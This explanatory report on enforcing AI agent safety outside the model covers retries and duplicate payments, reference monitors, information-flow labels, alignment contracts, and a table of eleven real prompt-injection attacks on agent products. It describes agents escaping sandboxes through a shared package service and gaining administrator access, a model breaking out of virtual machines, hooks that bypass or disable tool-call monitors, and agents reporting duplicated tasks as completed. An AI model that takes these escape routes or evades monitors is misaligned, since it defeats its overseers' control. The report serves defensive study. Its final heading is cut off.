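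The late check's effectiveness also depends on what it compares. A simple method is to give each record a version number and stop the write if the number has changed. This method blocked 80% of the writes in cases where the change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit log. A check of the specific facts that make the action safe blocked none of those writes, but it missed all five kinds of hazard that its list of facts left out. Removing the facts about policy from the list let through unsafe writes in 7% to 8% of decisions. These percentages depend on the mix of cases the researchers wrote, so they aren't estimates of how often approvals go stale in practice.

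The model is an unreliable way to keep track of the version number. When the check used the number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions were unsafe. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record. When the runtime used its own note of the version, no unsafe write got through.

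### A payment that goes through twice

Retries can cause harm by repeating an action that was right the first time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a payment succeeds, its confirmation gets lost, and a retry pays again.

Suppose a harness sends 10,000 payment requests to a bank, and in 2% of cases the bank makes the payment but the confirmation never arrives. If the harness retries each of those requests once, the bank makes 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 payments twice.

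Switching retries off is not a good solution. Suppose another 1% of requests get lost on the way to the bank. The harness then receives 300 identical timeouts, 200 for payments that went through and 100 for payments that didn't. Retrying all of them makes 200 double payments, and retrying none leaves 100 bills unpaid.

A unique number for each payment, called an idempotency key, solves both problems. The harness sends the same number with the original request and the retry. The bank records every number it has processed. If a number arrives again, the bank returns the original confirmation without making another payment. Of the 300 retries, 200 now produce only a confirmation and 100 produce a first payment.

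The number has to stay the same across attempts at one payment and differ between payments. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time interval. If software recomputed the number for a retry in the next interval, the number would change and the payment would again be made twice. If the user wanted two identical payments within one interval, they would count as one.

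The model can't prevent these double payments if the harness's network code retries the request, because the model makes one request and receives one confirmation whether the bank paid once or twice. The failure is model-triggered when the model requests the payment, and model-independent when a scheduled script does.

Li, a Microsoft researcher, measured the effect of such retries in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026). Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injected faults into agents' requests. A run succeeded if every required action happened and none happened more times than it should have. The table gives success rates for runs with a fault.

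| Model | Model handles the error | Network code retries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 48% |

Automatic retries made every model worse and narrowed the gap between the best and the worst from 20 points to 3. Better models had learned to check whether a timed-out action had taken effect, but the retry ran before they could check.

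### When the model handles the retry itself

Letting the model decide whether to repeat an action works for some faults. When only the confirmation was missing and the service's records showed what had happened, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs and two weaker ones in 18%. Every task in these runs included an instruction that each action should happen exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models, on faults they could have resolved by checking the records.

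Checking the records before retrying fails when the first request is still on its way. The model finds no payment, sends the request again, and both go through. This happened in 56% of the leading models' runs with such a delay. Li proves that no model can avoid it in general. Suppose a request times out. In one case it never takes effect, and in the other it takes effect after a delay δ. An agent that always finishes the task within time *T* in the first case must send the request again. If δ is longer than *T* plus the time an effect takes to appear in the records, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both cases when it decides, so it also sends the request again in the second case and the action happens twice.

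The proof assumes that the service accepts no request numbers and that nobody knows an upper limit on the delay δ. If the limit is known, the agent can wait that long before checking. When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking raised success to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, success was only 84% even with a one-hour wait.

In another fault, the network delivered a single request twice and the model received only a success message. Eight models caused duplicates in 74% or 75% of these runs. A ninth, GPT-4.1, reached 85%, but it completed only part of the experiment. The counterfactual test predicts near-identical results like these for a failure that the model can't observe.

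Adding request numbers to every service that needed them cut duplicates from 28% to 4% overall, with the same models. The models supplied a number in 98% of runs without special instructions. None of the 432 delayed requests that a model repeated under the original number took effect twice. The remaining duplicates occurred when a model left the number off the first attempt or changed it for the second. A harness could prevent both errors by assigning the number itself.

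A model can also be too cautious about retrying. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that counting only duplicates rewards a model that never retries. In the bank example, such a model would leave the 100 bills unpaid. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, found this excess caution in runs where the first request had not taken effect. Models recovered properly in 39 of 576 runs with the original instructions and in all 576 with clearer ones.

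Li's services are simulated and the faults are deliberate, so the results don't show how often agents charge people twice in practice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, which suggests that users would be slow to find out.

### Requests that continue after the agent stops

A delayed request can also be carried out after the agent that sent it has stopped. Suppose an agent asks a service to install new software on a company's servers, and the user notices a mistake and presses "stop". The harness ends the loop, but the service already has the request and installs the software a minute later. Even a model that would have agreed to stop at once can't prevent the installation, because the harness no longer calls it.

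The number of such requests grows with the number of agents at work. If a team of agents sends 12 requests a minute and each takes 90 seconds, an average of 12 × 1.5 = 18 are outstanding whenever the user presses "stop". (These numbers are invented too.)

Sharma and Shah argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) that ending an agent should include canceling its outstanding requests, revoking its access tokens and closing its sessions. Where a service can't cancel a request, the system should record what someone must do to undo or contain the effect. They propose a design and don't measure how often canceled agents cause harm. In Li's simulation, requests still on their way when a run ends also take effect, but the simulation tests retries, not cancellation.

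When a task exceeds its time limit, SemaClaw's scheduler for teams of agents marks it as timed out and removes its agent from the list of active workers. This changes the scheduler's records but can't recall a request the agent has already sent. The scheduler also counts a timed-out task as finished when deciding whether dependent tasks may begin, so that one failure doesn't hold up the whole team. The next agent could therefore start repairing a database before the previous agent's last change arrives.

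## Safety guarantees that must be enforced outside the model

A scheduled script or an automatic retry can act without calling the model, so a check that reliably stops such actions has to run outside the model. Computer scientists worked out the theory of these checks in the 1970s, when the untrusted party was a user of a shared computer.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user could write a program to take over the operating system and read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of what the user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each protected object, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing,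 in the cells.

The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson adds that if a system exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze. By this rule, if a harness checks the model's tool calls but not the harness's own hooks, every installed hook becomes part of its security apparatus.

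Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on behalf of a user's program. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze. The largest agent harnesses, at about a million lines of code, are also too large to analyze.

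Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them. Every known attempt had succeeded, and a failed one would have left the system's security unknown. Attack experiments on agents have the same limit, because a harness that blocks the attacks in 40 test cases may still have a path that nobody checks.

The trusted computing base is security engineers' term for all the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. It includes the monitor, its policy, and whatever they depend on, such as the operating system. If the monitor can stop a deletion no matter what the model requests, the model does not need to be part of the trusted computing base.

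### Least privilege and information flow

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Complete mediation, which matches Anderson's rule about access, is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Another, least privilege, gives every program and user only the rights that the job requires. A formatting hook needs to change project files and has no use for the user's login keys or the network, but in Claude Code it runs with all of the user's rights.

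These principles control who can reach the data, but not what happens to it afterward. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key. Each tool call is within the agent's permissions, but together they publish the key.

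Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and passing the labels on to everything computed from that data. The configuration file would be labeled "secret", the copy would inherit the label, and the monitor would block the publication.

A language model makes labels hard to track because its output may depend on anything in its context. A cautious system therefore has to give the output *y* every label found on the pieces of context *c*₁ to *c*ₙ:

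L(*y*) = L(*c*₁) ∪ L(*c*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*c*ₙ)

Once an agent has read a secret file and an untrusted web page, everything it writes with both in its context is labeled secret and untrusted, even a note about the time of a meeting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and elsewhere, calls this label explosion. Systems can allow exceptions, such as a user releasing one specific document, but someone has to authorize each exception safely.

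### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can't enforce every policy. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which ones a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions in a run must be enough to tell whether that run complies, and a run that has broken the policy can't become compliant later. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. If a run violates one, some finite beginning of the run already violates it.

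"No process contacts an unknown server" is a safety property because a monitor can stop the run at the first attempt. "The nightly backup eventually finishes" is not a safety property, because a backup that hasn't finished yet might still do so. Some guarantees, such as making a payment exactly once, combine both kinds of property. A monitor can enforce that the payment happens at most once, but not that it happens at all. It can also reject an altered message, but it can't force a relay to deliver the original.

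Rules about information flow fail for a different reason, since one run may not show whether a leak occurred. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary and then emails "See you at 3". If it would have sent that message whatever the salary, it leaked nothing. But if it had arranged to write "at 3" for salaries above $100,000 and "at 4" for the rest, the email reveals that the salary is above $100,000. The actions in the run are identical in both cases, so a monitor can't tell them apart. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after reading a salary, but that also blocks harmless email. Label tracking enforces a stricter rule of this kind.

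### Five principles and eleven attacks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this older work to agents, arguing that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. Its five principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance of the trusted computing base, secure information flow, and allowance for human error. Human error can defeat the other four when a user approves a request without understanding it, an administrator writes an overly permissive policy, or a developer leaves a bug in the monitor.

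The paper analyzes eleven attacks that security researchers had demonstrated on real products. It finds a violation of secure information flow in all eleven, which suggests that the category is too broad to distinguish between them. The table shows what else went wrong, according to the paper's summary. (Its detailed descriptions add further violations for the ChatGPT memory and Cursor attacks.)

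| Target | What the agent or application did | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link that the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (files) | Exposed its whole file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | Sent stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | Saved planted instructions, then leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
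| Amp | Changed its own settings so that unauthorized code could run | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser that stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Printed control codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal data from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | Human error |
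| Cursor | Leaked secrets after reading a planted ticket in an issue tracker | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leaked API keys through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a desktop | Pasted a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |

Some of the missing checks were simple. Amp could have prevented the agent from editing Amp's settings file. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly exempted a common network test.

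All eleven attacks began with text that someone had planted where the model would read it, and a model that ignored the text would have prevented the harm. Under the counterfactual test, they are therefore model-decided failures. They are good evidence for enforcing safety outside the model, because the same check can stop an action whichever model an attacker has tricked into requesting it. The evidence that no model could prevent some failures comes instead from hooks, relays and schedulers, which the eleven cases don't include.

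The paper argues against relying on the model mainly because attackers have repeatedly defeated defenses built into models, first in image classifiers and then in language models. It accepts that training can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the agent less useful. But if an administrator removes a permission from an explicit policy and changes nothing else, everything the policy used to forbid stays forbidden. Further training does not guarantee this, because it may weaken an old refusal while adding a new one.

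One objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs escaped their sandboxes without an outside attacker directing them. The sandboxes restricted direct network connections, but the agents could send outside requests through a shared service for downloading software packages. They could also use the service to communicate with agents in other sandboxes. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

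The paper attributes the escape to incomplete mediation and excessive privileges, and argues that the escape doesn't show that containment is impossible. That is a fair reading, but it is made in hindsight. Almost any escape will look like incomplete mediation once someone has found the path. Finding every such path beforehand is harder, and the paper concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

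### A credential-stealing hook under two monitors

The package service had access that the agents lacked, and no monitor checked what it did for them. A hook's command similarly skips the checks on the model's tool calls.

Suppose a plugin update adds a hook that copies the user's stored passwords when a session starts, one of the attack objectives in the HookPry experiments. Suppose also that the user's policy forbids extensions from reading the password file and forbids anything from contacting an unlisted server. The table compares two places to enforce that policy.

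| What happens | Monitor on the model's tool calls | Monitor on all processes |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts, and the harness starts the hook's command | Receives no request | Sees a new process and applies the rules for extensions |
| The command tries to open the password file | Receives no request | Denies access |
| The command tries to contact an outside server | Receives no request | Denies the connection |
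| The model asks to edit a project file | Checks the edit and allows it | Checks the edit and allows it |

Both monitors are outside the model and have the same policy, but only one stops the theft. The monitor on tool calls misses it because it never receives the request. It correctly decides every request it does receive, and its log shows no wrongdoing by the agent. Stricter rules or a more intelligent reviewer would not help. A hook that runs after a file edit bypasses this monitor in the same way.

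Monitoring only some of the ways a process can start does little to stop an attacker who can choose among them. If 95 of every 100 processes in a session come from tool calls, a monitor on tool calls still gives no protection against a malicious hook among the other five.

The monitor may itself be a hook. *YUL* (2026) explains that some hooks can approve or reject the model's tool calls before they run, which makes hooks a convenient place for a security check. But the check then runs with the same user rights as any other hook. Unless something else protects the harness's settings, a malicious hook could edit them to disable the check. Such a monitor would fail Anderson's tamper-resistance requirement as well as the one on access.

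The monitor on all processes has to run beneath the harness, in the operating system or a container, and cover the harness and everything it starts. A sandbox around only the commands that the model requests would miss those that the harness runs on its own, such as the hook's command. The rules also have to differ by program. The harness needs the user's API key to reach the model provider, so the agent would stop working if every program were blocked from reading the key. The rules have to let the harness read it but block the hook's command, which would normally inherit the same rights.

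This design has weaknesses too. A plugin that deploys software may have a good reason to read credentials, but it could then send them to a listed address, such as the site that hosts the user's own code. Preventing this requires controlling where information flows as well as what the plugin can access. A process monitor also captures little about what an action means. It can detect that a mail program contacted the mail server but may not identify the message's recipient, who is named in the model's tool call. Checks on tool calls are therefore still useful for deciding whether the model's requests are appropriate, but they can't be the only checks.

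### A guarantee for each path

A process monitor would not stop a relay from altering a reply or a bank from paying twice. Preventing those failures requires other mechanisms, some of them outside the user's computer.

| Guarantee | Path it closes | Mechanism | What must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authorized updates run | Commands added by a plugin update | The loader compares each hook, and every file it runs, with the version the user approved | The loader, the approved version and the person who approved it |
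| Extensions stay within limits | Hooks and tools that read or send too much | The operating system restricts each extension's files, processes and connections | The operating system, the sandbox and the policy |
| Requests and results arrive unchanged | Relays and hooks that alter messages | The provider signs its replies, or an attested relay forwards them; the runtime keeps original tool results | The signing key or the enclave hardware, the runtime, and the tool that produced the result |
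| Each action happens at most once | Automatic retries and duplicated messages | The harness assigns a request number, and the service refuses repeats | The harness's numbering and the service's records |
| Revoked permissions stop working | Scheduled jobs and requests that outlive an agent | The service checks the current permission as the action takes effect | The service, and the system that tells it about the revocation |
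| Logs show what happened | Hidden side effects and altered evidence | A recorder outside the harness stores process and network activity where the agent can't change it | The recorder, the operating system and the storage |

Each guarantee in the table still requires trust, but in components that don't depend on how the model behaves. The guarantees also depend on one another. An authorized update may still contain harmful code, since approval shows only that someone accepted that version. Limits on extensions therefore remain necessary. A log doesn't prevent failures by itself, but without one an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model or a hook read the password file.

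Limits are especially hard to enforce on tools that run on someone else's server. Adam and colleagues propose four steps for doing so. The first is an automated analysis of the tool's code that lists every kind of effect the tool can have, such as writing files or using the network. In their example, the analysis reveals that a tool presented as only writing a file also sends usage statistics.

The analysis can't predict which file a tool will write, because that depends on the request. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual file name or address at run time. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect, and attestation confirms that the server is running the analyzed code.

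Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on one real tool server, where it verified the sandboxes and found unprotected effects. The prototype is designed to handle careless or confused developers and does not cover manipulation of the server's operating system. The user must also trust the analysis program, the sandbox library and the attestation.

### Typed capabilities

A stricter approach is to make some harmful programs impossible to run. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TACIT, in which the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of making ordinary tool calls. A compiler checks each program and rejects unsafe ones before they run.

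The check relies on capabilities. A capability is a value in the program that grants access to a resource, such as a folder or a network address, and code that doesn't hold the capability can't use the resource. The compiler records which capabilities each function might use. For example, *A* →{*f*} *B* is the type of a function that turns an *A* into a *B* and may use the file *f*, while *A* → *B* is the type of a function that uses no capabilities.

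TACIT puts confidential data in a wrapper called Classified, and agent code can process the contents only with functions whose types include no access to files or other outside resources. If an agent has to summarize a confidential contract, the compiler accepts a function that summarizes it and wraps the result again, but rejects one that also writes the contract to an ordinary file, because that function's type includes the file. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text and the agent sees only a row of asterisks. A separate, trusted model on the user's side reads the contract, so the agent's own model never receives it.

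The guarantee is that a program which compiles can't use a resource it has no capability for or pass classified data to one. It depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, TACIT's library and the software that runs the programs all work correctly.
- The trusted model keeps nothing from one request to the next.
- The agent's programs don't start outside programs that do harm, because the compiler can't check those.
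- Nobody extracts information from side effects such as how long a program takes.

Earlier papers, one of them co-written by Odersky, give computer-checked proofs for the underlying type system. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that no such proof exists yet for the restricted version of Scala that TACIT uses.

The TACIT evaluation ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of these, planted text was meant to make the agent reveal secrets during an ordinary task, and in the other 11 the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, the compiler enforced the rule and neither model leaked any. Zero leaks in 131 trials rules out only leak rates above about 2%, so the compiler's rule itself is the stronger evidence. In a separate test on four standard sets of attack tasks, TACIT blocked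 every attack but one.

In tests, TACIT did little to reduce agents' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs for the customer-service tasks needed a retry, usually only one, and the compiler typically took less than a second. However, the agents had little reason to attempt anything forbidden in these benchmarks, so the results mostly show how writing Scala affects performance. In the secrets experiment, where the wrapper did forbid some actions, the two models still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the ordinary tasks.

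TACIT works as a tool server that an existing agent can connect to, and it checks only the programs that the agent submits. If the harness has a malicious hook, the harness will run the hook's command without sending it to the Scala compiler. The hook could therefore steal passwords even though the guarantee holds for every program the agent submitted.

### Alignment contracts

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) check effects just before they happen, whatever program causes them. A contract lists what an agent may affect and how. In their main example, a security firm uses an agent to test a client's website. The agent may make at most 10,000 requests, only to subdomains of example.com and only to fetch information. It may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the firm's dashboard.

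For each proposed effect *e*, the monitor checks five conditions:

- The target is within the contract's scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not forbid it.
- The effect stays within every budget.
- Any declared disclosure goes to a permitted recipient.

If *e*₁ to *e*ₖ are the effects that have already happened, the condition for a budget B is:

cost(*e*) + cost(*e*₁) + … + cost(*e*ₖ) ≤ B

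The monitor allows the 10,000th request because the total, 1 + 9,999, does not exceed the limit of 10,000, and it blocks the next one. It also blocks requests to any other domain, whether a redirect or a planted instruction led the agent there.

The main theorem is that for every finite sequence *P* of proposed effects, the effects that the monitor lets through comply with the contract *C*:

Run_*C*(*P*) ⊨ *C*

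The proof starts with an empty sequence, which complies, and considers effects one at a time. If a new effect fails any of the five conditions, the monitor drops it and the sequence stays the same. If it meets all five, the longer sequence also complies. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the theorem holds even if an attacker controls the model. David and colleagues checked the formal core with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

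The theorem depends on an assumption called Effect Observability, which is difficult to satisfy. Every effect on the network, files or processes must reach the monitor, accurately described, before it happens. If that holds, a hook's command reaches the monitor like any other effect, and the example contract blocks the command because it forbids starting programs. If the monitor receives only the model's tool calls, the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. David and colleagues make the same point about tools that bypass the monitor.

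Meeting the assumption may take more than one monitor. The operating system can detect that a program is opening a connection, but web encryption hides whether the request fetches information or changes something. A proxy that handles requests before encryption can distinguish the two, but only for traffic that goes through it. An operator could combine both monitors by having the operating system block every connection that bypasses the proxy.

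Even then, the theorem covers only what the event descriptions contain. They include the destination and size of a message but not its text, so an agent could hide a password inside a permitted request. The monitor will also enforce whatever contract it is given, even a badly written one.

The five checks should need little computation. If the monitor keeps a running total for each budget, the work per effect depends on the number of budgets and declared disclosures, not on the length of the session. The website example needs one addition and one comparison for its budget. These amounts are calculated rather than measured, because David and colleagues did not build a monitor. A real one would also need time to interpret requests and look up addresses.

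The work lost when enforcement blocks an agent's actions may be a bigger drawback than the computing time enforcement uses. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent specification, verification and enforcement. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call for independent replication of this single result. They also found that existing runtime monitors guarantee safety only for single steps or short sequences, so a monitor could approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole.

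## What outside enforcement cannot decide

A monitor can limit an agent to 10,000 requests and one address because a program can count requests and compare addresses. Much of what people want from an agent is harder to check. Someone who tells an agent "do not share sensitive data" or "do not cause harm" expects it to work out what is sensitive and what would be harmful, and the answers depend on who is involved and what they have agreed to. Outside controls can't make these judgments by themselves, which is the best reason to keep improving the model.

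### Two identical emails

Suppose Maria manages an office, and her agent can read her mail and send messages from her account. An employee named Tom writes to her that he will have medical treatment on Thursdays. In one version, he asks her to tell his team leader, Priya, and in the other, he asks her to tell nobody at work. In both versions, the agent writes to Priya, "Tom will be away on Thursdays for medical treatment."

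The first email does what Tom asked and the second betrays his confidence, but the account, tool, recipient and text are the same. An access rule allows or blocks an action based only on a description of it. If the two emails have the same description, any rule must allow both or block both. A ban on medical information would stop the second email, but it would also stop the one Tom wanted Priya to have.

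*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyzes such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which evaluates a flow of information by five parameters.

| Parameter | Email Tom wanted | Email Tom forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Maria's agent | Maria's agent |
| Receiver | Priya | Priya |
| Subject (whose information it is) | Tom | Tom |
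| Type of information | Medical | Medical |
| Transmission principle (the conditions for passing it on) | Tom asked Maria to tell Priya | Tom asked Maria to tell nobody |

Only the last parameter differs, and it doesn't appear in either email. A developer could supply it by keeping a register of who has consented to what, and a rule based on that register could be used to distinguish the two emails.

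More specific rules can prevent some of these failures. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes an agent that had permission to call a booking service and used it on someone else's reservation. A rule about whose reservations the agent may change would have prevented that, because a booking service normally records who made each one. But Tom's wish exists only as a sentence in his message, so a person or a model has to read it, recognize it as a request to keep something confidential and record it correctly before any rule can use it. The next such request may have a different condition, such as "not until Friday" or "only if she asks".

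A model that has Tom's message in its context can make the distinction directly, and training can make it better at this. If Tom made his request by phone, the model can't make the distinction any better than the rule can, and the most it can do is ask Maria.

### How well models judge such cases

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of judgment with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that company policy had already authorized the user's assistant to reply or said only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent should have sent nothing, but Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the others.

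SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88% and 85%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training dealt with the typical wording of attacks, not with what the user had authorized. This counts against only one kind of training, and both models are well behind the current best. But in experiments that included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents let permission for one request carry over to another in the same message in up to 65% of cases.

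Prompt-injection filters did no better. Two classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the emails that claimed authority, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, since the emails contained none of the phrases that such classifiers learn to detect and the classifiers had no access to the user's request.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can solve the problem. For example, an email may claim that the department head has approved a refund. A policy that ignores such claims blocks genuine approvals, but one that accepts them lets forgeries through. A better model has the same problem if it has no evidence about which claim is true. The argument is much weaker when the agent can look up the approval in a system that the sender can't change. A well-trained model would check when necessary, but the harness would have to provide a trustworthy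 place to check.

### Turning a wish into a policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between what people mean and what a monitor can check. Older systems narrow this gap with layers, each making the decisions for which it has the relevant facts. An operating system decides which programs may write to which files, and a browser decides which cookies to send to which site. A phone app's developer also knows in advance what the app is for and can choose its permissions once. But an agent's task changes with every request, and the agent turns broad instructions into low-level commands with no layers in between.

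Somebody therefore has to write a policy for each task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that users have to choose between policies in ordinary language, which are unreliable, and formal languages, which they can't use. One remedy is to have a model translate ordinary language into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does this with a loop in which a model drafts the rules and a model criticizes them. On a set of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written instructions than rules programmers had coded by hand. However, a rule can cover an instruction without meaning the same thing.

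A correct translation would meet a stricter standard, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls mutual entailment. If *N* is the text and *P* the formal policy, then for every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

*P* allows *a* in *s* if and only if *N* permits *a* in *s*

When *N* is "do not share sensitive data", the right-hand side has no definite answer until someone defines "sensitive" in terms the monitor can check. Even then, comparing an ambiguous text with a precise rule takes judgment, so an automated comparison will sometimes be wrong. The paper proposes limiting how far *N* and *P* can diverge, but leaves finding such a limit as an open problem.

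Errors in translating a written policy into rules are serious because a monitor enforces them along with the correct rules. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the translating model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition, and enforcement cannot recover the missing intent.

A second loss can occur after the translation. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the formal policy records this correctly. The system then issues the agent a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is:

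effects that the controls allow ⊆ effects that the policy allows

Here an email to Bob belongs to the first set but not the second. Software can sometimes check this condition, because both sides can be stated formally. It can't check in the same way whether the policy captured what the user wanted.

### A policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that writes a new policy for every request. Before the agent starts work, a model drafts the rules from the request and some trusted facts, such as the user's contact list. Ordinary code then enforces them. The drafting model never reads incoming emails, so an attacker can't use an email to change the policy.

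They compared it with fixed policies on 20 office tasks. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Forwarding them was appropriate only when the user had asked the agent to carry out such requests.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
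| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security result comes from a single planted email, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It does show that a policy written for the task can avoid a choice that fixed rules force on the user.

The policies are still crude. For the request "respond to any that are urgent", Conseca allowed mail from the user to any work address if the subject line contained "urgent". That rule would let the agent send Tom's medical news to the whole company with "urgent" in the subject line, and would block an urgent reply that lacked the word there. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the policies depend on how well the drafting model understands the user's preferences and social norms. They also note that the drafting model, because it is isolated for protection, cannot predict what a request like "carry out the tasks in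 my manager's email" will require.

A monitor can refuse an action, but it doesn't look for a better one, and improving its policies doesn't change that. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that can prepare a report on the user's computer or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. If the user's permissions cover both plans, a monitor allows either. The model, or whatever software does the planning, has to choose the one that discloses less.

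### Predicting harm

"Do not cause harm" adds a further difficulty because it concerns consequences. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that no procedure can always decide whether an action by a sufficiently powerful system will cause harm. To see the basic idea, imagine a program that runs another program to the end and then erases a hospital's records. The first program causes harm exactly when the second finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it finishes.

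The proof applies to any decision procedure, including a model, so it is not an argument for relying on the model. A monitor can work within this limit by blocking every program that it can't show to be safe, but this also blocks many useful ones. A model can instead estimate a program's likely consequences, but it will sometimes be wrong.

### Agents that break out

Some critics doubt that the monitor will keep controlling the agent's actions as models improve. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a tester's report that GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers often use for isolation. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine gives such a model too many possible weaknesses to exploit. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, argues that agents in separate sandboxes can influence one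 another through any service they share, and that personal agents have to share email and documents to do their work.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes such escapes to incomplete enforcement and also argues that explicit rules have advantages over a model's judgment. People can see which rule decided a case, and engineers can check the rules against a specification without waiting for an attack. This is a good argument for better containment, but some gaps may remain, so it does not justify depending on containment alone.

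Alignment helps here by reducing the number of agents that look for a gap. Suppose each agent that tries to escape has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training leaves only 10 that try, it is about 1%. (The numbers are invented, and agents that share discoveries would do better than this.)

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected a year earlier. If failures became ten times rarer but ten times more damaging, the expected loss would stay the same.

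### What failed at OpenAI in July 2026

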